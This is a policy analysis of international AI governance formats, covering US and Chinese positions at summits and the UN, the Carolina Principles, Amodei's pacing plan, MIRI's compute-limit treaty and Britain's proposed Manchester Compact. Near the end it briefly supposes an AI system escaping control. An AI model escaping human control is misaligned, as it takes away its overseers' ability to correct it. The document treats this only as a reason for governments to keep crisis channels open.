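| Moderate | Bias, robustness, explainability, cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, licensing, watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, liability, pilot schemes, limits on data and computing power |

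Shared topics can hide different concerns. A Chinese safety benchmark tests whether models will help with hazardous chemicals, but it classes such help as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. In American documents, the concern is whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than it would be with the internet alone.

Siddiqui and colleagues did not formally measure whether different researchers would label the same passage alike. President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded, features heavily on the American side. A single set of documents from 2024 can't show who influenced whom, or whether companies did what they wrote. None of the study's eight categories of risk covers censorship or political freedom, so strong overlap on reliability is no evidence about the part of China's approach that critics object to most. That overlap does suggest that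 a joint text confined to safety could leave that dispute aside.

### Weighing the costs and benefits

The final claim, that a rival's presence does more harm than good, is a judgement that the texts cannot settle. Air Street considers the benefits small because it doubts that China's government would be an honest partner on safety. It cites research on China's habit of concealing disasters, including a four-month cover-up of the 2002 SARS outbreak. That record is a serious reason not to rely on unverified promises, but it also makes a working channel to Beijing more valuable, since other countries would need early warning of an AI accident in China.

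Singer sees greater benefits and proposes cooperation on emergency preparedness and on ways to verify safety tests. He also warns that, apart from any effect on status, some technical exchanges about safety could help China build more capable AI, so he wants Britain to examine each exchange carefully.

The evidence for the critics' four claims is uneven. Beijing did gain some status from the Bletchley invitation, and larger groups do seem to drop democratic language, whether or not China signs. There is almost no evidence that a summit makes Chinese information control more attractive to third countries, yet the argument that inviting China does more harm than good depends heavily on that claim. Supporters of inviting China have a similar weakness, because they can show that Chinese companies borrowed from the Seoul commitments but not that an invitation caused the borrowing or made Chinese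 models safer.

The critics would have a stronger case against a joint text on disinformation or harmful content, because a government could then present its censorship as compliance with an international agreement.

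## American objections to both formats

A middle-power host has to consider the United States as well as China. The United States did not publicly object to China's presence at Bletchley, but it has since refused to sign one summit statement on AI and voted against two UN texts.

American officials have objected to international work on AI on three grounds. The first is who takes part, where the objection is usually to China. The second is what the participants decide, especially new regulation. The third is who would hold the power to decide, for example the United Nations or another central body.

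A host needs a different remedy for each American objection: leaving China off the guest list, softening the text, or not giving power to a new body. A host that misreads the objection may exclude China and still not get an American signature.

The table is a rough judgement of which objections applied in each case.

| Case | Company | Content | Authority | American response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
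| Bletchley, November 2023 | Only for testing models | No | No | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | In part | Yes | Unclear | Refused to sign |
| UN scientific panel, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly this | Voted against |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | No | No | In a speech, though the text gave no body any power | Endorsed |
| G20 ministers, September 2026 | To South Africa, not China | No | No | Drafted and endorsed |
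| Russian draft at the UN, November 2026 | Not stated | Yes | Probably | Voted against |

### From Bletchley to Paris

The Biden administration objected to including China in some kinds of work but not others. It left responsibility for China's invitation to Bletchley with Britain and signed the summit's declaration, but it kept model testing among allies, both at the summit and in the network of safety institutes. It also dealt with Beijing directly. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The administration also accepted a role for the UN, supporting the 2024 Global Digital Compact, in which governments promised to create the scientific panel and the Dialogue that the Trump administration later criticised.

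American policy changed within weeks of Trump's return to office. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and criticised European rules for burdening American technology companies. The United States then refused to sign the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which China signed.

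Vance also harshly criticized authoritarian governments. He warned other countries that partnering with them on technology meant chaining themselves to a master who would seize their information infrastructure. But this was advice about what to buy and whom to build with, and he gave it at a summit that a Chinese vice premier also attended. Washington gave no detailed public explanation for refusing to sign, so its reasons have to be inferred from the speech, which was mostly about regulation.

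Britain didn't sign either, but its reasons were nearly the opposite of the American ones. The government said it agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. Many observers suspected that Britain was following Washington, which the government denied. If its stated reasons were sincere, France could not have satisfied both governments with the same changes. Stronger passages on security and governance might have won Britain over but made the statement even less attractive to Vance.

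### The votes at the United Nations

The Trump administration did not initially oppose the UN panel, which the General Assembly created by consensus, along with the Dialogue, in August 2025. The American delegation was evidently willing to stand alone, since at the same meeting it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

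A month later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. When the Assembly met in February 2026 to appoint the panel's experts, the United States asked for the recorded vote in which only Paraguay voted with it. Earlier in the same meeting, the Assembly had filled two seats on another UN body without a vote, and one of them went to an American.

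The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 2026). She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. According to AP (2026), she also said that Washington would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the experts had not been selected transparently. The Trump administration would instead support work among "like-minded nations".

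That statement contains all three objections, but authority seems to have mattered most. The panel cannot regulate anyone, so the complaint about regulation was about what the UN might do later. The United States must have known about Chinese influence when it let the panel go ahead in 2025, because China was already a UN member. The selection of experts was new, and the United States objected to the panel "as currently constituted". But a complaint about selection alone would not have applied to the Dialogue, which any member can attend.

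The appeal to like-minded nations persuaded few of them. AP reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, along with China and Russia. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the panel's Russian expert. Britain's representative also worried about the panel's independence, but responded by urging the experts to agree on working procedures and publish them.

The United States took part in the Dialogue when it opened in Geneva in July, but only at working level. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that a senior adviser from the White House science office spoke there about adoption and economic growth. Voting against a body therefore doesn't always stop the United States from attending its meetings.

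In November 2026 Washington had much more support in opposing a UN text on AI. Russia had put forward a draft resolution in the Assembly's economic committee, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-authors. It was meant to support the panel and the Dialogue, and the Russian news site 72news.ru (2026) reports that it affirmed the UN's central role in discussions of AI. China, India and Brazil voted for it. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, and the full Assembly is due to consider it in December. (Russian reports give 42 abstentions, and EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47.)

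The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Its allies mostly gave other reasons. EconoTimes reports that Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and that the EU complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. A Russian diplomat dismissed such arguments as tricks and told the state news agency RIA Novosti that Western governments disliked the passages on wider access to technology and on preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI, according to the Russian technology site CNews (2026).

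Whichever account is right, governments that had backed the panel in February voted in November against a draft written to support it. The choice of sponsor and the procedure probably both mattered. A middle power that wants the UN to do more on AI has a good chance of keeping the support of other democracies despite American objections if it doesn't try to reopen what they have already agreed.

### What Washington accepted in New Delhi

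Later in the same month as the panel vote, the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, even though Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI at the summit. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because he was objecting to an authority that the declaration did not create.

The same US administration rejected the Paris statement but endorsed the one from New Delhi, a meeting in the same series. China signed both, so its signature can't explain the difference. The content is a more likely explanation, since only the Paris statement referred to human rights.

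Other changes may also have influenced the American decision to sign. At the time of the Paris summit, the administration was only three weeks old and in open dispute with the EU over technology rules. It may also have been more willing to do a favour for India than for France. With only two summits to compare, nobody can separate these influences. If India did choose its wording partly to get the American signature, it accepted in exchange a text that requires almost nothing of anyone.

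### The Carolina Principles

The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026, so it could draft its own text. On 1 and 2 September, Kratsios and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, hosted the group's technology ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The ministers agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), a list of 24 aims covering a technology's development from research through testing to wide use. The document never mentions AI by name, although AI dominated the meeting.

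Most of the aims concern research funding, public procurement, training and other ways to help new technologies reach the market. The regulatory ones are in the last group:

- Governments should apply the rules they already have for each sector, "where appropriate".
- New regulation should deal with novel problems that existing law cannot adequately address.
- When governments consider a rule, they should take into account what people lose if a technology arrives late or never.

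For example, the existing financial regulator would normally oversee a bank's use of AI to decide who gets a loan. A general-purpose model that could help someone design a pathogen belongs to no single sector, and the Principles leave room for a new rule about it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked the meeting to set up safety tests for AI systems, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026). The Principles neither forbid such tests nor call for them.

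Several accounts described the text as stricter than it is. A Bloomberg report in Business Standard says the Principles urge governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. Neither the Principles nor the longer statement that ministers adopted with them (G20, 2026) contains such a clause. Rozen and Whittington of Reuters report that Kratsios also told delegates the signing countries had agreed to avoid writing entirely new AI regulations, but did not give reporters a copy of the text. An earlier draft may have been stricter, or Kratsios may have been describing the result he wanted.

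The looser wording helps to explain how the EU could agree. The EU can keep its AI Act and describe the Act's rules for general-purpose models as a response to a gap. The Principles are also non-binding, let members apply them flexibly, and call on each to "preserve national sovereignty". Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice president for technology, said in Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026) that the two sides often end up with very similar safeguards, which in America come through the courts. Even so, the EU endorsed a document that the Trump administration was presenting as a rejection of the European approach.

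The United States got only part of what it wanted in the ministers' statement. Lutnick had argued that AI companies should be free to train on copyrighted material as "fair use". The ministers left the matter to each member's legal process, and mentioned both the prior consent of rights holders and exceptions to copyright. But they agreed to identify and address "unnecessary data localization mandates", meaning rules that make companies store data inside a country, and requirements to hand over technology. American companies have long complained about both in China. Because the statement covers only "unnecessary" localization mandates, each government can still defend the rules it has.

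Lutnick announced that all the G20 nations had endorsed the Principles, and Kratsios said that China had signed. China's science minister, Yin Hejun, attended. But the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond when Rozen and Whittington asked about it, and Chinese state media showed no pride in the agreement. A week later Global Times published a commentary by a Fudan University scholar, *“卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算* (2026) ("The Carolina Principles Hide America's Selfish Calculations"), that did not mention China's endorsement. The scholar argued that Washington wanted light rules abroad so that its companies could sell more, and that it had chosen the G20 over the G7 because a group including China, India and Brazil would give American ideas wider acceptance.

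The agreement also did little to bring the two governments' positions closer. At the Security Council later that month, the American representative again opposed global governance of AI while China called for restrictions and close cooperation, CNews reports. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused some major powers of trying to preserve their superiority through monopoly.

The G20's leaders are due to consider the Principles for formal adoption at their summit on 14 and 15 December 2026, at Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami. As of 5 December, it was unclear whether they would adopt the text unchanged. Trump expects to meet Xi there, while Russia will send a senior official in Vladimir Putin's place, according to AP's *Trump Says He Doesn't Expect Putin To Attend Florida G20 Summit* (2026).

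### Who was missing from the American G20

"All the G20 nations" probably did not include South Africa. Bizcommunity's *G20 rift widens as South Africa excluded from key finance discussions* (2026) reports that the United States had refused to accredit South African officials for the group's finance meetings in April, which in effect shut the country out for the rest of the year. Trump accuses South Africa of genocide against white Afrikaners, a claim that analysts widely dispute. SABC News' *Lamola criticises G20 silence over SA’s exclusion from US meetings* (2026) reports that in September South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, was disappointed that other members had not spoken up for his country. The Principles come from the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", which does not imply that every member took part.

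So the Trump administration does care who attends when it is the host, but it excluded a democracy and invited China and Russia. The Florida guest list suggests that it also cares about authority. Washington did not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and other international organisations, explaining that it had invited only the leaders of sovereign states, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Сега's *САЩ не поканиха Украйна на Г-20* ("The US Did Not Invite Ukraine to the G20").

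Other governments can also object to who else is invited. When the G20's foreign ministers met in Atlanta in October, European officials refused to stand next to Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, and the American hosts cancelled the group photograph. If a European or Japanese host gets Washington to accept China, some of its other guests may object more to Russia.

### Whether content matters more than company

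On one reading of this record, Washington objects more to what a meeting decides than to who attends. Under two very different presidents, it has endorsed texts alongside China at Bletchley, New Delhi and Chapel Hill, and it has pressed the same views on content in meetings without any rivals. In Montréal, Kratsios opened a meeting of G7 technology ministers by warning against undue regulatory burdens, although he also said that complete deregulation would not bring the full benefits of AI, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Tanner and colleagues point out that the G7 leaders' texts from Evian in June 2026 left out the Hiroshima Process, but they do not say who wanted it left out. At a Pax Silica summit later that month, Jacob Helberg also rejected a global framework for governing AI, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI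 governance* (2026).

Global Times' *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026) concludes that Washington prefers small groups of close allies because it wants to keep the power to set the rules. The claim about power is more convincing than the claim about small groups. American officials have praised cooperation among like-minded countries, but they have not used these groups to write strict rules, and in September they took their own text to a group that includes China.

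Regulatory content does not fully explain the American objections. The United States voted against the UN panel, which had almost no regulatory content. The Trump administration also practises some of the oversight that it discourages elsewhere. It reviews advanced models before release, and Sam Altman of OpenAI told Axios that the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it". The administration seems to object less to testing than to other governments, or an international body, deciding how testing should work.

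If this reading is right, inviting China makes little difference to American support, so a middle-power host should focus on the wording of the agreement. National regulators would have to carry out whatever the participants agree, and creating a new central body would be a mistake. To support a rule on AI-designed pathogens, the host could quote the Carolina Principles, which reserve new regulation for dangers that existing law doesn't cover. The US government might still refuse, but it would have to explain why its own wording didn't apply.

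### Whether China is welcome only when little is at stake

The more sceptical reading is that American officials accept China in a meeting because the meeting doesn't matter. None of the three texts that both countries endorsed is binding. According to Business Standard, Lutnick said in Chapel Hill that he saw no reason to ease the export controls on advanced chips, so China's endorsement won it no concession on the issue it cares about most. The United States took part in groups without China when the work involved the dangerous capabilities of particular models, both at Bletchley and in the testing network. The Global Times commentary describes the American approach as spreading technology to partners and restricting competitors.

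The United States had commercial interests at stake in Chapel Hill, but it took on no obligation that could require it to give anything up. American companies want to sell AI abroad with as few new rules as possible, and a text that the whole G20 supports is more useful for that than one from the G7 alone. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security told Reuters that improvements in Chinese models had made it more urgent for Washington to keep other countries using American technology.

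The United States has also avoided demanding obligations to its friends. It has not ratified the Council of Europe's convention, and the Hiroshima code is voluntary. American AI diplomacy therefore normally has low stakes, whether or not China is present. The United States treats China differently by withholding chips and test results from it.

The direct talks between the United States and China are the best evidence against the sceptical reading. The channel for serious incidents and the expected exchange of testing methods are practical matters, and Washington has been willing to discuss them with its main rival when no third country ran the meeting. A middle power hosting a summit may therefore have more trouble getting the United States to do serious work with China than Washington has arranging that work itself.

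No host has yet tested whether the United States cares more about what is proposed at a meeting or who attends. To find out, a host would have to present a proposal that Washington likes and that involves some real exchange, such as sharing the results of tests of whether AI models can help people make biological weapons, at a meeting where China is a full participant. If the United States agreed, that would suggest the proposal matters more. If it agreed only after China had left, the sceptics of inclusive meetings would be right about the work that matters most for safety.

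Until then, a cautious host should assume that the United States and China will both sign a general declaration, but that the United States will share sensitive technical work with China only on terms it controls. The host can also go ahead without an American signature, as 117 governments did when they appointed the UN panel. Doing so is much easier for a body that summarises published research than for one that needs access to American companies' unreleased models.

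## Ways of combining the two formats

A host can invite different countries to different sessions. Britain kept some sessions at Bletchley for its allies while China attended the others. Governments can also combine the formats over time. A few willing states can write strict rules and let others in later, or the United States and China can make a deal and then bring in everyone else. A large group can agree on principles and leave the detailed work to a smaller one.

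### Admitting countries in stages

In 1996 Downs, Rocke and Barsoom wrote that they did not know whether governments had to choose between deep agreements and broad ones. Two years later, in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, they described a way to partly avoid that choice. Most research had examined why governments want to cooperate, but this paper examines what standards a growing group should set for new members, and in what order and how fast it should admit them.

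In one model, the states that most want to cooperate start a small group with strict rules, then admit others, the most willing first. This can lead to deeper cooperation than if all the states had started together, even when the final members are the same.

Suppose seven states rate how strict they want a rule to be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their preferences are 9, 8, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2. If all seven start together and decide by simple majority, the rule is 5, the middle state's preference. If the three strictest states start alone, their rule is 8.

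Suppose those three also require a three-quarters majority to change the rule, then admit the other four one at a time, starting with the most willing. All four newcomers want a looser rule, and so does the founder that prefers 7. But after each admission, the members who want a looser rule are one vote short. When all seven have joined, five want a looser rule but six votes are required, so the rule is still 8.

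The order of entry matters here only because the founders made their rule hard to change. If a simple majority could change it, the rule would fall to 5 once everyone had joined. The GATT and the World Trade Organization have a different problem because their members normally decide by consensus. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* explores whether such a body becomes less able to promote cooperation as it grows. Consensus protects existing rules but also lets any newcomer block stricter ones, so founders who expect to tighten their rules later need to settle the voting system before admitting new members.

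The example also assumes that the last state, which wants a rule of 2, would rather accept 8 than stay outside. It will accept 8 only if membership brings large benefits or staying out puts it at a serious disadvantage.

The European Union is probably the best case for staged admission. Six countries started its predecessor in the 1950s, and the EU now has 27 members. Candidates must adopt its existing law before they join, and they accept this because membership gives them access to a very large market. But candidacy doesn't always lead to membership. Turkey has been a candidate since 1999.

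Other successful bodies grew without this kind of selection. Gilligan (2004) points out that much of the GATT's growth was a formality, because former colonies of its members could join easily. The founders of the postwar monetary system wanted as many members as possible, and seemed willing to admit states with little enthusiasm for fixed exchange rates.

### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

The best-known plan of this kind for AI is the coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed in June 2026, which would later admit others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei (2026) applies a similar sequence to the speed of AI development. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

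The plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own staff have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

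Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order. Anthropic committed to the first immediately. The second depends on the American government, because competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that they would need an exemption.

For the third step, Amodei suggests a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Infobae reports that he compares this limit to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and considers it barely possible. Although the first SALT agreement was mostly a freeze, a freeze could be a deep commitment for AI. If progress is speeding up, a company held to today's pace would soon be doing much less than it had planned.

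The plan sensibly puts verification first, since a limit on progress means little if nobody can check it. Verification has also spread among companies much as Downs and colleagues would suggest, with the keenest going first. After Anthropic made its commitment, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But access inside a company doesn't guarantee that outsiders will learn much. In a parliamentary hearing that November, the Labour MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted a lot of an evaluator's published evidence (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

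In the model, Downs and colleagues would first admit the states most willing to accept strict rules, while Amodei begins with democracies. The United States, the most important democracy, is not among the most willing. Alberto writes that Trump rejected the slowdown and said "whoever wins AI wins". The keenest governments may be the 22, led by Norway and Finland, that adopted a declaration on frontier AI safety at the United Nations that same month. Neither the United States nor Britain signed it. A group that started with those 22 could agree on strict rules quickly, but without the United States it would have no authority over most of the developers the rules were meant for.

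### Late entry and the rival

A state that arrives late may reject rules it had no part in writing. Alberto reports that China's state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance. China did accept the OECD's general principles in 2019, but a limit on training new models would be much harder to accept on a rival's terms.

China's entry into the World Trade Organization shows that patience can get a state to accept a group's rules but can't ensure that the state follows them. China negotiated for about fifteen years and joined in 2001 on terms that existing members had largely set, because the benefits of trade were large enough to make this worthwhile. But critics still accuse it of breaking many of its promises.

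A rival may also conclude that the founders never intend to admit it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would not let any slowdown help Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He also wants to keep the chip controls. This is understandable, since an American company that slowed down while its Chinese competitors sped up would make nobody safer. But his position gives Beijing the same reason for doubt as his June coalition did.

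The September plan partly answers both problems, because its third step describes coordination between governments and doesn't require China to join the democracies' group. China could negotiate the terms of a global agreement even if it had no say in the standards that democracies adopted among themselves. But the democracies would have to be willing to reopen some of those standards. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* describes a November follow-up in which Amodei presents his principles for AI laws as a minimum. If China would not accept that minimum, the two sides would have to find a narrower subject or stop negotiating.

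### An agreement led by the United States and China

Starting with the rival avoids the problem of late entry, at least for the state whose absence matters most. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until somebody knows how to build it safely.

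They begin with the United States and China because neither could achieve much alone. They estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody else did, the next developer might reach the same point in a couple of years. The agreement therefore needs the two leading powers first and almost everyone else soon after.

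The two governments would form an executive council that could later expand. Scher and colleagues keep it small at the start because fewer parties would then have to agree to any change. The proposal limits the computation used to train a new model, which they measure in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations:

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
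| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring by the coalition |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, by their estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones with that much compute. The agreement would also forbid research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect.

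Neither government would have to take the other's word that it was complying. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a few suppliers. The coalition would locate the chips that already exist and track new ones from the factory. It could use company reports, electricity consumption, intelligence work, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Monitors would then check whether a data centre was running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training a new one. Research is harder to monitor than chips, so for research the proposal relies on legal bans, interviews and whistleblowers.

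Other states that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused could face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a dangerous project, a step that could start a serious international crisis.

The case for this design is strong if the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe. It would bind the two governments that fear each other most, and whose countries have most of the world's AI compute. They wouldn't need to share values or trust each other. In the invented five-state example, state A would accept strict rules only if its rival D did too, and this design would meet that condition.

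The proposal also has major drawbacks, many of which are acknowledged in its text. The United States would give up its lead. Both countries would lose the benefits of more capable AI, inspections could expose secrets, and some of the powers involved could help an authoritarian government. Readers who think superintelligence is distant, or that companies can make it safe as they develop it, will find these drawbacks far too great.

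A further weakness is that a fixed limit on computation allows stronger models every year, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same computation. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their proposal would be sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but they warned that advances in AI could make it less effective and acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. Amodei writes that AI has since begun to advance much faster because it increasingly helps to build its successors.

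### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments' own talks in 2026 have been far more modest. In May Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. By November the two sides had agreed on a regular dialogue, a channel for serious incidents and, according to Bessent, human involvement in military decisions. He also expected them to exchange testing methods.

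Nothing in this list limits how fast either country develops AI or lets one inspect the other. The two governments have started with subjects on which cooperation requires little sacrifice. Both would like to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, and neither loses any advantage by warning the other about an accident.

The exchange of testing methods could matter more, if it happens. Two governments that use the same tests can at least understand each other's results, and any later limit based on a model's capabilities would need a shared way to measure them. But shared tests don't show whether a laboratory has another model it never tested. To resemble the MIRI proposal, the talks would have to include some form of access.

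For the moment, they are better evidence that the two rivals can discuss AI risks than that they can restrain each other. Discussion is still useful, because a government that detects an escaping AI system or a large cyberattack will want to know whom to call.

### What middle powers lose and gain

A deal between two powers leaves a country such as Britain or Japan without a vote on rules that would affect its companies and security. Britain and South Korea also lose their role as summit hosts, because Washington and Beijing can talk without them. Under the MIRI proposal, a middle power that disliked the result would face pressure from both of its largest potential suppliers. Even a modest deal could deprive countries of open-weight models they rely on, if the two governments restricted the release of such models to keep powerful ones away from non-state actors.

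On the other hand, a middle power can't by itself make the leading developers safe, and it would benefit from an effective agreement whether or not it had helped to write one. Such an agreement might leave it no more dependent than it is now. The Carnegie Endowment points out that it is already unclear whether, and on what terms, Britain will have access to advanced AI from American and Chinese companies.

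Some middle powers could bargain for a place on the council, which Scher and colleagues expect to expand to states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. The Netherlands has leverage through ASML's chipmaking machines, and South Korea through the memory chips that AI systems need. Britain has less control over hardware but more experience in testing. Its AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American equivalent, according to the Associated Press.

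A government that wants a seat will therefore do better to offer something the two powers need than to complain about being left out. It should make the offer early, because once a council of two has rules that work, it has little reason to reopen them for a third member.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain plans to start with the broader format. Burnham wants the G20 to sign the Manchester Compact at a summit scheduled for 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

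Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. He told the UN General Assembly in September that the G20 had formed small working groups to agree on principles that each country would apply itself (ABC Color, *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"*, 2026). This is the best case for combining broad principles with a smaller group to carry them out. Leaders set the direction, committees of regulators and central bankers worked out detailed rules on matters such as bank capital, and governments put these into national law.

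Conditions were more favourable in 2008, though. Every large economy wanted to stop the crisis, and the United States hosted the first G20 leaders' summit. On AI, the United States and China each hope to gain from being ahead, and no serious accident has yet given them a similarly urgent reason to cooperate.

Four safeguards are the starting point for the Compact. The table combines the version in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) with what Burnham told MPs on 30 November 2026. The last column is a judgement about where negotiations might be difficult.

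| Safeguard | What it asks for | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | Easy to accept in general, hard to define in a test |
| Transparency | Developers disclose the risks they know about and report incidents quickly | A report may reveal a weakness to a rival |
| Independent verification | Outside experts check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories | Inspectors would see valuable secrets |
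| AI for good | Models serve science and medicine, and bad actors can't get them | China supports making AI technology openly available |

These are topics for negotiation more than rules. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said they needed a great deal of work, according to a Politico report summarised in Greek by enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. The Prime Minister's Office says the AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet near Miami on 14 December, so the technical side may soon become clearer.

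### Who would carry it out

Politico's report also cites a senior figure who knew about the government's discussions and said Britain needs something close to a "coalition of the willing". Another person told Politico that success would be a huge victory for middle powers. Politico compared the plan with the coalition of the same name for Ukraine, which had spent almost two years on a postwar security arrangement that did not yet exist.

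Some people in the British government imagine a two-stage plan, enikos.gr reports. Countries would begin with technical standards, many already under discussion, that AI companies could largely supervise themselves. A formal global agreement on regulation would come later, though the United States, China or both would probably resist it. The plan also resembles staged admission, except that the commitments grow over time instead of the membership.

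It is unclear who would be in the coalition. One obvious place to start is the signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish declaration, including Germany, Canada, Ireland and Australia. Burnham has faced criticism for not joining them. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, called them Britain's "natural allies" (Hughes, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). Burnham replied that his G20 plan would bring such initiatives together.

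Britain is cautious partly because of Washington. According to a report on the Armenian site Mitk.am, a person familiar with the government's thinking said it wanted to promote cooperation but feared that signing formal agreements at this stage would alienate the White House. In the same report, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has represented Britain in UN work on AI, worried about the opposite risk, that France, Canada and the EU would push Britain out of the coordinating role if they could.

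The international network of government testing bodies, which Britain coordinates, is another candidate, and more practical for writing standards. But in September the American administration told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain until American testers had cleared them, Mitk.am reports. The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* cites reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute. A smaller group can therefore agree on excellent standards and still depend on Washington for access to the models it needs to test.

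### The American and Chinese positions

The United States has rejected the general idea. Hours before Burnham's speech in September, Trump told the UN that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI. The Associated Press also quotes his view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

But American policy leaves Burnham some room. Neither of Trump's statements was about the Compact, whose four safeguards Burnham published only in November. The two countries announced a partnership on AI in defence on the same day as the UN speeches, and the Carolina Principles, which the G20 endorsed that month, allow new rules for problems that existing law can't handle. Britain would have to present the Compact as standards that each country applies itself, because calling it global regulation would invite the objection that Trump has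 already made.

China's position on the Compact itself is less clear. Beijing should be able to accept the general language, since it resembles parts of China's own governance initiative. But it might see a coalition of the willing as another exclusive group, particularly if the members wrote standards that Chinese companies had to meet. Politico quotes a Labour MP as saying that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

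Burnham could also proceed without unanimous support. According to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, the G20 adopted a leaders' declaration in Johannesburg in November 2025 that included passages on AI, although the United States stayed away and declined to join it. That precedent is useful for a statement of principles, but much less so for verification inside American laboratories.

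The opposite danger is that everyone signs something as undemanding as the New Delhi declaration. Britain could reduce this danger by using the Compact to name the smaller group and state what it must deliver. Otherwise governments could endorse the four safeguards in Manchester and leave nobody responsible for them.

Time is also short. Jonathan Black, who negotiated for British prime ministers at the G20, told Politico that the officials' meetings in December or January and in March usually decide what a summit will try to agree on. Burnham has said that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards, so he needs some countries to start before the text meant to guide them is ready.

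### Matching the design to the problem

A government can use different designs for different problems. It should ask who has to take part for the work to be useful, and what members would have to reveal to one another.

Many countries can contribute reports of AI incidents, for example, but only a few should see details that would help an attacker. Clubs have begun to include other countries in this work. During its 2026 G7 presidency, France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in discussions that covered incident sharing, as Tanner and colleagues report. The United States and China would still need their direct channel in an emergency between them, because neither will want to explain the situation to twenty governments first.

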